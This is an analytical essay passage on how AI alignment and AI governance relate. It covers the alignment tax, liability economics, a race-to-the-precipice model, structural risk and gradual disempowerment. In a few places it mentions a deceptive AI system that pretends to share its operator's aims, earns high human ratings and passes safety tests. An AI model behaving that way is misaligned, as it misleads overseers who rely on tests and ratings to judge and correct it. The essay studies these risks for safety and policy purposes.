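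Some governance also appears inside the alignment branch. Christiano divides that branch into work that reduces what developers give up by insisting on alignment and work that gets them to accept the remaining loss. The latter may involve persuading companies or negotiating agreements between them, which is governance in the ordinary sense. The tree is therefore poor evidence that the two fields are cleanly separate. It fits better with the claim that they depend on each other, because an aligned system will be deployed only if somebody can build it and somebody is willing to accept the loss.

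Other people later redrew the tree, and one version puts alignment under "delegation", Andrew Critch and David Krueger's term for people handing tasks to AI systems. In this version, alignment is the case where one person delegates to one system. The other cases involve several people, several systems or both, and solving alignment may not solve them. For example, two trading systems could each do exactly what their owners want and together still crash a market.

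Commenting on this version, Shah agreed that aligning single systems with single people doesn't guarantee a good outcome. He still thought it worth working on because it is a well-defined technical problem that researchers can study in advance without guessing what governments will do. He argued that a solution would also help with the harder cases, because someone who wanted a fair outcome for many people could build a system that aims at what people mean by fairness. He thought governments, courts, police and antitrust authorities were better placed than technical researchers to handle the remaining problems, and that his own advantage lay in technical work.

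This is a persuasive reason for Shah to do technical work. But it holds for the whole problem only if existing institutions can handle their share, and Dafoe's agenda gives several reasons to doubt that they can. Shah did say that the other work was obviously important, and that people typically did it under the name of AI governance.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up by insisting on an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The blog post *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularizing the term.

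The word "tax" can mislead, since no government collects this tax and much of it isn't money. In their encyclopedia-style entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara count extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. They describe two extremes. With "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

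Both extremes are about performance, so they can obscure delay and expense. An aligned system might match its rival on every task but arrive a year later, which would still give a developer in a hurry a reason to skip alignment. Conversely, alignment that triples the cost of building a system is far from the maximum if the finished system works well and earns many times what it cost.

Christiano proposes reducing the alignment tax and getting developers to accept it. Researchers can reduce it by improving the algorithms that are easiest to align until they are competitive, or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use.

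For algorithms that learn, alignment can fail in two ways. The developers may choose the wrong training objective, as happened in the boat race. Or they may choose the right objective but get a system that learns a different one. Suppose they train an agent to reach the exit of a maze, and every maze in training has a red arrow at the exit. If they then move the arrow, the agent may head for the arrow and ignore the exit. Researchers call the task of choosing the objective outer alignment and the task of making sure the system adopts it inner alignment.

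Some proposed solutions would add to the tax. In "debate", for example, developers train AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, hoping that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The extra computation and the judges' time cost money, and a cheaper method that worked equally well would lower the tax.

Whether developers pay the alignment tax depends on their willingness. Policymakers or researchers might persuade individual companies to accept the cost, or competitors might agree to accept it together. Greater willingness can partly replace technical progress. If alignment costs twice as much as developers will accept, research that halves the cost closes the gap, and so does an agreement that doubles what they will accept. This substitution fails at Max Tax, where no amount of willingness produces a useful aligned system.

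### Fifty percent or two years

Yudkowsky proposed a lower bound on the tax in February 2017, in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He compared two imaginary projects with similar computing resources and the same ideas about how to make AI capable. One takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

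If the careless project takes two years, the careful one needs at least three. If the careless one takes four years, the two limits coincide and the careful one needs at least six. If it takes ten, the careful one needs at least twelve, which is only 20 percent longer. The extra time gives the careful project only a better than one-in-four chance of success, so a developer who wanted to be nearly certain would presumably need longer. Yudkowsky's figure also appears in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue quoted in *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*. There it applies to a project that takes security seriously, and one of the characters calls it "a very, very optimistic lower bound".

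Much of the support for the figure comes from other kinds of engineering. Arbital lists demands that usually increase development time by at least 50 percent, such as never failing catastrophically, or working the first time in conditions that nobody can test in advance. An aligned superintelligence would have to meet several of these demands at once. Nobody can repair a space probe after launch, so engineers check it exhaustively beforehand. NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects, but Yudkowsky says each line cost a hundred times the usual amount. He also guessed that surgery on people takes at least 50 percent longer than equally complex surgery on large plants would if killing a tenth of the plants were acceptable.

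These comparisons make it very plausible that reliability takes extra money or time, but they are weaker evidence for the specific number. Yudkowsky offered them without data, as analogies that seemed obvious to him, and several concern money, while his claim concerns time. A company can sometimes spend more money to finish sooner, but extra staff don't help much when each step depends on the one before.

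He also argued that planners are too optimistic, especially in AI, where researchers once assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. Anyone who expects alignment to add only 10 percent to the work should therefore suspect that they have imagined the case where everything goes well. This is sensible advice for estimating the extra work, but a project that is careless about alignment will also run late. If both projects overrun by the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same.

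He also listed specific things that would delay the careful team. It can't let the system rewrite large parts of itself, so people have to do some of the work that the careless team leaves to the system. The careful team also builds tools to inspect the system, possibly including a separate AI. It doesn't rent computers from Amazon, because it doesn't trust Amazon with the code. People review every major action, which limits how fast the system can act. If something inexplicable happens, the careful team stops to find out why, while the careless team tries patches until the program runs again.

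Yudkowsky expected some of this list to be wrong but thought his conclusion would still hold, because anyone with a concrete plan for alignment would have some list of burdensome precautions. He reasoned that engineers who don't fully understand a system can't tell in advance which part will come close to failing, so they have to overbuild all of it.

Parts of the list now look dated. He assumed that a careful team couldn't just use an enormous neural network for functions it needed to trust, but the leading developers have since built their systems almost entirely out of such networks. Depending on one's view of those developers, this suggests either that the tax is lower than he thought or that nobody is making the sacrifices alignment requires.

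### The safety production function

Dafoe approached the same question through what he called the safety production function, which describes how much safety a developer gets for given inputs. The possible inputs include money, talent, computing power, time for evaluation, and limits on what the system can do, such as limits on its speed, its generality or the equipment it controls. Dafoe also lists a workplace where people feel able to report risks. That input is institutional, so the function already mixes technical and social inputs.

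The tax is a single figure for what it takes to reach an acceptable level of safety. The production function also describes how much safety a developer gets by stopping early, which can matter just as much. Suppose that a newly finished system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that twenty months of safety work would bring this close to zero. If each month removes one percentage point, a developer who can spare only six months reduces the risk to 14 percent. If the work has no effect until all of it is finished, six months achieve nothing, and the developer may as well launch at once. The full tax is twenty months in both cases, but in the second, extra months reduce the risk only if they bring the total to twenty.

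Dafoe sorted opinions about the difficulty of safety into three grades by cost, measured in money, time or whatever else is most appropriate. If safety is easy, modest effort prevents catastrophe with high reliability, for perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the cost of developing the system. If it is of medium difficulty, it costs 10 to 100 percent, and if it is hard or nearly impossible, it costs more than that. He added a separate category for people who say we don't know. Yudkowsky's minimum falls in the medium grade for any careless project shorter than twenty years, but the actual cost could be high enough to fall in the hard grade.

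Most of the disagreement within the medium grade is about incentives. Dafoe describes several views. One is that companies will pay for safety willingly, and another is that they will pay after a few accidents. A third is that incentives will never be quite right but people will muddle through, as they have so far with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. The more pessimistic view is that developers won't take the necessary care because they want profit and power, are overconfident, and have conflicting theories about what is safe. He thought this most likely if careless development produces no warning accidents, and if two more years of work on the finished system would make the problem manageable while a rushed job would almost certainly fail. So two people could agree that safety costs 50 percent extra and still disagree about whether anyone needs to intervene.

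### Why a developer might decline a good bargain

Suppose aligning a system costs its developer 10 units and reduces the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. The disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, so alignment prevents 100 units of harm on average. Society as a whole would gain 100 units for a cost of 10.

The developer, however, would bear only 5 percent of the harm, through lost customers, damaged equipment and so on. Its own expected saving is 5 percent of 100 units, or 5 units. It would have to pay 10 units to save 5, so it declines, and it needn't be malicious or ignorant to do so. This is the negative externality that Dafoe had in mind.

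In general, the developer pays when its share of the harm, multiplied by the reduction in probability and by the size of the harm, exceeds the tax. There are two obvious ways to change its decision here. If the law makes it liable for more than 10 percent of the harm, it saves more than 10 units and aligns the system. If research brings the tax below 5 units, it aligns the system without any change in the law. Smaller steps in both directions also work: with a tax of 7, a share of 8 percent is enough. (The figures are invented, and the developer is assumed to care only about averages.)

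The calculation supports the view that alignment and governance depend on each other more clearly than the view that one contains the other or that they are separate. Cheaper alignment lets a weaker law succeed, and a stronger law makes a more expensive technique worth using. Whether additional money should go to alignment or governance depends on how hard it would be to cut the tax from 10 to 5 compared with raising the developer's share from 5 to 10 percent, which the calculation doesn't measure.

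Liability deters less when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose the law makes the developer responsible for the entire 1,000 units, but the company is worth only 80. Alignment then saves it at most 10 percent of 80, or 8 units, so it still declines to align the system. Liability would deter nobody from risking a disaster that leaves no functioning courts. A rule that applies before deployment, such as a required test or licence, avoids this problem but needs a test that can tell an aligned system from one that only appears aligned.

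The developer also acts on its own estimate of the risk. If it believes that alignment would reduce the chance of disaster by only 2 percentage points, it expects alignment to prevent 20 units of harm, and it would have to be liable for more than half of that harm before it would pay for alignment. A liability rule that would work on a well-informed company can therefore fail on an overconfident one.

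But the calculation may leave out a large private benefit of alignment. The essay *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment* predicts that society will respond intensely, if clumsily, to AGI, and will probably obstruct deployment unless the developer has a convincing solution to alignment. It compares this to the pandemic lockdowns, which showed that societies can be very cautious. Suppose that launching the system is worth 50 units to the developer, and that without alignment there is a 20 percent chance that the authorities block it. If alignment removes that chance, it is worth another 10 units to the developer. This raises its total private benefit from 5 to 15 units, which exceeds the alignment tax of 10, so the developer chooses to align the system.

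This would be welcome, and it needs no new liability law. But it does need a public or a regulator willing to stop a launch, so it is hardly an argument that governance is unnecessary. The essay itself concedes that the response might be totally ineffectual. The authorities, too, would demand confidence in the system, and the easiest way to supply it may be an impressive set of test results, which the pretender could provide.

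Competition complicates the decision further. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance, so money spent on avoiding disaster can't be used to keep up with competitors.

### What developers have measured

Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to lead OpenAI's safety team, wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* around the start of 2023. It divides the tax into three parts that a company could try to measure. The performance tax is how much worse the system does than an unaligned baseline. The development tax is what the company spends on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who give feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained base model and having a version aligned enough to release.

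Leike's main example was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further with human feedback to follow instructions. Researchers had usually measured the performance tax as the drop in scores on standard tests after this kind of training. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the new training. Leike noted that such training sometimes raises scores on several tests, which makes the performance tax negative.

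Falling test scores are hard to compare with a budget, so he suggested converting them into computing power. One asks how much more computation the aligned model needs in use to perform as well as the baseline. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation, a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike put this second case at 40 percent, apparently by counting all four answers as extra when the baseline would have produced one of them anyway.)

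Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, which straddles Dafoe's easy and medium grades. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so the percentage should fall as models grow. Alignment work that costs 10 units, for example, would fall from 10 percent of a model's development cost to 1 percent if the model cost 1,000 units to develop instead of 100. However, Leike expected companies to spend more on aligning their larger models because more was at stake. The time to deployment had fallen from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three, because the team could reuse data and code.

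These numbers are encouraging about the alignment of systems like GPT-3, and they suggest that safety does not always make a product worse. Customers wanted a model that follows instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to do this work. But the numbers are an insider's estimates for a model that is now several generations old, and Leike warned against projecting the trend in deployment time. He wrote that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, because people will struggle to judge whether the answers are good. They would then need help from other AI systems, and developers were still building the tools for that.

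The larger gap is that the 5 to 20 percent covers only the cost of behaviour that human raters judge to be good. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to produce answers that people rated highly, and a system that only pretended to share its operator's aims would have learned to do the same. Nobody can measure the cost of building a system that is really trying to help without a way to tell whether it is. The estimates also leave out the cost of caution after training, such as sales lost when a company holds back a system that passed its tests but that its engineers don't understand.

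Leike hoped that AI systems would do much of the later alignment research, and thought that a large performance tax would matter less there. A laboratory can tolerate a slow or clumsy research assistant because the assistant doesn't have to compete for customers. But if alignment research couldn't keep pace with capabilities, he wrote, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he called a very difficult coordination problem.

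## Structural risk as an argument for putting governance first

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, which is one reason a pause is hard to coordinate. The danger then comes from the developers' situation, even if none of them is malicious and all their software works. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that AI policy discussions were neglecting such cases. They called for a "structural perspective", drawing on social scientists' distinction between structure (the environment and incentives people face) and agency (what a particular person does).

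Most analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this drew attention to the last step before a harm, when a person misuses a system or a system behaves in an unintended way. People then think of policies that address that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty. The full chain of causes is often much longer, with more places to intervene.

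Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the railways of 1914 to illustrate structural risk. On one prominent interpretation of the First World War, Europe's interlocking train schedules meant that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves, and were unsure what the others would do, therefore made decisions that led to a huge war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

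People worried about misuse imagine preventing harm by changing a malicious person's motives or denying them access to the technology, and people worried about accidents imagine preventing it with a more patient or competent engineer. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that, in many situations, changing any one person would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

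### From AI to the environment, and back

AI can change the environment in which people make decisions. Dafoe's 2018 agenda lists great-power war as one of four catastrophic risks, and the clearest case in the 2019 article is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI becomes good enough at combining satellite images and undersea sensor readings for a state to locate its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival may fear losing its weapons if it waits. In a crisis, it then has a reason to strike first, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI could therefore contribute to a war in which neither side uses autonomous weapons.

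Zwetsloot and Dafoe said the plausibility of this scenario was not yet clear. They gave other examples too. AI may help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders, which would increase the pressure to break into a rival's networks early. It may also favour very large companies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and make personal data cheaper to collect and sell.

The environment also affects how people build AI. In early 2018 an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering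 closing the self-driving unit.

Armies face similar pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". He knew such weapons could cause accidents, but no court or regulator has authority over both armies, so neither can count on the other to hold back.

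### From a perspective to a priority

The article's own recommendation is modest. It asks for the structural perspective to complement the other two, for more social scientists and historians to work on AI, and for more thought about international norms and institutions. But someone who wants to put governance first could build a stronger argument from it:

- AI can cause grave harm with no culprit and no faulty system.
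- Competition also causes harms that look like ordinary accidents.
- Only institutions can change the conditions that produce these harms.
- Work on AI safety should therefore be set within governance.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a weaker claim that allows for other remedies. They wrote that when a situation pushes people toward risky action, changing the structure is "often the most, and sometimes the only, effective policy direction".

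The claim that harm can occur without a culprit holds for technology in general. Dafoe's 2020 essay gives the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving armoured warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, all of which are hard to trace to one negligent or malicious person. For AI, the gravest examples were forecasts. "No culprit" is also a slight exaggeration, since somebody would have to order a nuclear strike. The argument needs only the weaker claim that another reasonable leader in the same position would probably have done the same.

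For the claim about accidents, the Uber crash is good evidence that commercial pressure can lead a company to disable a working safety device. But one crash can't show how often this happens or whether more competition would make it more common. A formal model can at least show what would have to be true for careful people to race into a disaster.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

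A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on the model's "enmity" parameter. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes one percentage point more likely, which loses it 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to cut safety, and its rival has the same reason.

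They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from another small cut is also 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with an expected value of 0.5. In equilibrium, each can expect only 0.25.

When each team knows only its own capability, a team that finds out it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. For example, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety of 0.6, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, which gives the follower slightly less than a 30 percent chance of success. If the follower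 stays behind, the leader has a 60 percent chance of success, which the follower values half as much as its own. Staying behind is therefore worth 0.3 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity were 1, staying behind would be worth nothing, and the leader would have to reduce its safety to 0.3.

Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

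| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every row, and so does having fewer teams. But if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. Surprisingly, information raises the risk. The race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

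The model supports the claim that competition can cause accidents even when everyone involved is rational and wants to avoid disaster. It doesn't estimate how likely real developers are to have an accident. It assumes that each increase in safety reduces progress by a fixed amount, that all rivals dislike each other equally, and that the race ends when one team wins. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The discussion also included the point that teams may need some safety to make an AI that works in the real world, in which case they wouldn't cut it to zero.

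### Does somebody else have to bear the harm?

A reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay objected that competition often makes products safer. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety because customers will pay for it. The reader agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but only because an unsafe AI endangers people who are neither its developers nor its customers. The reader wrote that AGI safety would not be a big problem if AGI threatened to kill only its developers and customers.

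Another commenter replied that carmakers took decades to include seat belts by default. But when Ford offered them as a $27 option, only 2 percent of buyers took it. This fits the view that competition leads companies to provide the safety customers want, and also shows that customers may want very little.

Dafoe answered that he meant safety for the developer, and maybe the world, rather than for a customer choosing a product. Competition will encourage safety that helps a developer win, so he worried about the part that doesn't. He also said that a race can happen without harm to outsiders, though such harm can make it much worse. A competitor may rationally accept more danger to keep up, as in the war of attrition, where each rival bears only its own losses.

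He defined competitive pressure as how much a contestant's chance of winning rises with extra investment. In a lottery this is zero, since effort makes no difference. It is also close to zero for a team so far ahead or behind that more effort wouldn't change the result, but it can be very high when two teams are level. "Competition" is therefore too crude a measure of danger, and the number of companies in a market is a poor guide to how strongly each is tempted to cut corners.

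Dafoe is right that self-inflicted risk is possible, and the 2013 model includes some, because a winner that causes a disaster loses its own prize. But the objection shows where outside intervention is easiest to justify. People who risk only their own lives and money can often be left to decide for themselves, while a developer that risks everybody's life is deciding for people who never agreed to it.

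### Can only institutions change the conditions?

Armstrong and colleagues used the race model to suggest ways to reduce the danger, including building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. These are all governance in a broad sense. They also suggested directing research toward approaches where taking risks gains a developer little, which is partly technical.

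The same formulas can be applied to a case the paper doesn't cover, in which alignment becomes easier. Suppose a new technique halves the progress a team gives up for each unit of safety. Mathematically, this is the same as doubling the maximum capability. For two teams with enmity of 1 who know each other's capabilities, the risk falls from 67 to 42 percent, as it would if diplomats halved the enmity. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, either change reduces the risk from 50 percent to zero. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 percent with the new technique and 56 percent with halved enmity.

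The alignment tax is part of the structure of the race, since it determines how much a developer loses by being careful. A purely technical advance can therefore change that structure, at least in this model. Calling the incentive "structural" describes how the danger arises but doesn't show that only an institution can remove it.

Institutions aren't guaranteed to help either. In the model, an agreement that only made developers reveal their capabilities could increase the risk. With two teams and enmity of 1, full disclosure raises it from 50 to 67 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can also hinder trust, and trust lowers enmity. Inspectors might avoid some of the problem by reporting on a laboratory's precautions without saying how close it is to finishing.

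In the Uber case, the chief executive alone could have changed some of the conditions by promising not to judge the self-driving unit by how smooth its demonstrations looked. That would have reduced the pressure inside the company but not the pressure from the market. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought regulation and legal liability were the usual domestic remedy, and that the biggest practical obstacle was regulators' lack of resources and competence.

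The claim about institutions is strongest between countries. A state that fears for its nuclear weapons won't be reassured that its rival's tracking software is perfectly aligned. It might be able to hide its submarines better on its own, but a lasting solution probably requires both sides to accept limits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that this takes a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them, and political means to punish violations. They took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which they said had held off the destabilising effects of new technologies at least for a while.

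Monitoring is on that list because institutions depend on technical work. Even where an institution is indispensable, it doesn't follow that the technical work is part of governance. The structural argument therefore gives good support to the claim that there is a dependence between technical work and governance, but very little to the claim that technical work is a part of governance.

### Whether structural risk is a category at all

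Some people later treated structural risk as a third category beside misuse and accidents. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, said it was meant primarily as a perspective for looking at any risk. The Uber crash was partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, but it also had structural causes. Researchers who publish a language model to improve their reputations may respond to a structural incentive, and a propagandist who then uses the model to spread lies is misusing it.

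If every risk has structural causes to some degree, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. This matters for anyone who uses structural risk to argue for the importance of governance. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives could reduce it compared with other remedies. The second question is more useful because it compares remedies directly, and a risk with mostly structural causes may still have an easy technical fix.

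Clarke and Whittlestone did think the structural perspective picks out two useful groups of cases. One is AI risks with structural causes, such as a gradual failure of alignment in which companies and armies hand control to AI systems to stay competitive. The other is risks that don't really seem to be about AI but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war, monopoly or a leak of dangerous biotechnology. Both groups overlap with misuse and accidents. They added that the avalanche example is essentially the same idea as Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", which leads to the same outcome no matter who carries it out.

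In a later comment below the post, one of its authors had doubts about even this much structure and wrote that the distinctions mostly introduce "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". The author thought the important point was that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of the three. One could call a case structural if it is "mostly" about incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

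Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, thought the other two labels, "accident" and "misuse", did more damage. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential.) He believed that most existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the disaster coming, but he expected reckless developers to ignore an obvious danger. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster, but he wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

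Some readers understood the terms "accident" and "structural" differently. Rohin Shah said that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" seemed to excuse everyone, by suggesting that the problem lay in the structure rather than with any specific person or organisation. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

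Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wanted to keep the distinction between AI disasters intended by the people who switched on the AI and those they didn't intend. In his experience, newcomers who hear about extinction assume that somebody must have ordered it. But he agreed that some disasters are neither accidents nor misuse, such as a war in which two countries' AI systems do what their generals want and everyone dies in the crossfire.

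Much of this dispute is about the connotations of words, but some of it is substantive, since alignment in the narrow sense wouldn't have prevented the war in the example. David Johnston, another commenter, concluded that reducing structural risk requires people to find out which actions are dangerous and stop others from taking them. An aligned AI might help with both, but as a means to that end. His conclusion is close to the view that governance comes first, although finding out which actions are dangerous is largely technical work.

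### Many systems, each doing its job

Since 2025 some researchers have studied such cases without putting them all under governance. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, examined what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. They sorted the failures by the systems' goals:

- Miscoordination: systems with the same goal fail to work together, like two driverless cars that follow incompatible rules for giving way.
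- Conflict: systems with different goals fail to cooperate, perhaps because their owners are rivals.
- Collusion: systems cooperate when people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high in a market.

The report also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures. Some are familiar from human politics, such as private information and the difficulty of making credible promises. Less familiar ones include the possibility that an error that is harmless in one system spreads through a network of systems, or that a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has.

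Hammond and colleagues state that aligning each system with its own user won't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge, which supports the claim that harm can occur without a faulty system. They recommend liability rules and ideas from financial market regulation, but also tests of how systems behave in groups, secure protocols for dealings between systems, and training methods that reward cooperation. Engineers would do much of this work, which is safety research that goes beyond aligning single systems. We therefore can't tell which field should solve a problem just from knowing that it is structural.

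The evidence for the largest risks is still thin. The report uses real events and experiments where it can, but in early 2025 it described advanced systems of this kind as rare or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. By its own account, it also almost entirely neglects the benefits, which might include AI systems that help people cooperate. A sceptic could argue that if aligned assistants help their owners find agreements, better alignment might reduce conflict even though it can't guarantee peace.

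### Value erosion and gradual disempowerment

Competition can erode values other than safety, and Dafoe listed this value erosion among the four risks in his 2018 agenda. His 2020 essay gives privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as examples of what economic competition may already be eroding.

Suppose two companies start at the same size. One keeps people in charge of important decisions, which slows it down, and grows by 5 percent a year. The other lets machines decide and grows by 8 percent. After fifty years the first company has only about a fifth of their combined business, even if nobody there has changed their mind about what matters. If its managers give in and copy the rival, human control disappears faster.

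Dafoe feared that, over a long period, competition could favour countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. He cited earlier versions of the idea by Bostrom and Christiano, and Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, which describes an economy where machine minds have displaced biological humans and compete at subsistence level.

The outcome depends on whether keeping the valuable thing slows growth, and on whether one competitor can escape a rule that binds the other. If customers prefer the company that keeps people in charge, that company may grow faster. If a law requires both companies to keep people in charge, neither is at a disadvantage. The reader who objected to Dafoe's account of safety also doubted his example of privacy. The reader thought privacy had suffered mainly because of governments and because consumers willingly gave it up for cheaper or better services.

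In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related worry, which they called "gradual disempowerment". They argued that people could permanently lose control of their future without a sudden jump in AI abilities or an open revolt by machines. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, create and take part. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose their wages and bargaining power. AI also produces more of what they read and watch, and governments depend less on their consent. A loss in one area makes it harder to resist losses in the others.

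The argument is structural because each step can make sense to the person who takes it. A company replaces a worker to save money, and a minister relies on an AI adviser because its advice is better. Defenders say the argument does not depend on misalignment in the ordinary sense, since an AI may faithfully serve a ministry's interests rather than those of the citizens or even the minister.

Some critics think this is much less likely than more familiar dangers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that such scenarios are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, arguing that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI might be the greater mistake. The figure is a guess, but the question is a good one,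 because losing control over a decision doesn't necessarily make the decision worse.

Other critics question whether the owners of the machines would lose out. If people own shares in companies run by AI, they should receive the profits, and if their AI assistants are honest, they can ask what is about to go wrong and what to do about it. On this view, the likely danger is that a few people gain far too much power, which would be bad for everyone else but wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole. Defenders answer that people can formally own something without controlling it. Officials still collect British taxes in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics reply that this history looks more like a struggle than a gradual drift, because kings lost that power through rebellions and executions, or the fear of them.

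Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, centres his criticism on struggle. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He says both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. They show a society sliding toward disaster without serious opposition, when one would expect strikes, political movements and conflict. People also react to what they believe is coming. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before anyone builds it.

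This is a fair objection to any structural argument that treats the outcome as fixed, a mistake Jedlička calls technological determinism. But he argues mainly from social theory and historical analogies, which can show that resistance is likely but not that it would succeed or come in time. Dafoe's worry is also compatible with plenty of resistance, because people who object to the slower company's decline may still lose their jobs to the faster company abroad.

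The permanence of a loss of influence therefore matters as much as its size. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI isn't enough, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. For example, a town that lets software run its buses still has control if the council can replace the software. But if nobody knows how to run the buses without it, the town may have lost control even though the council can still vote to replace the software.

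## What would still need solving if alignment were solved

If somebody published a cheap and reliable method of intent alignment that worked on every AI system without reducing performance, there would be no alignment tax and no pretender like the one in the hospital example.

Suppose a method that solves alignment were published. Any problem that remained the next day would be a residual problem. Which problems remain depends on how alignment is defined, so each candidate needs to be checked twice, first assuming the published method and then assuming a wider kind of alignment, in which a system does what is good for everyone it affects even if its operator would prefer something else.

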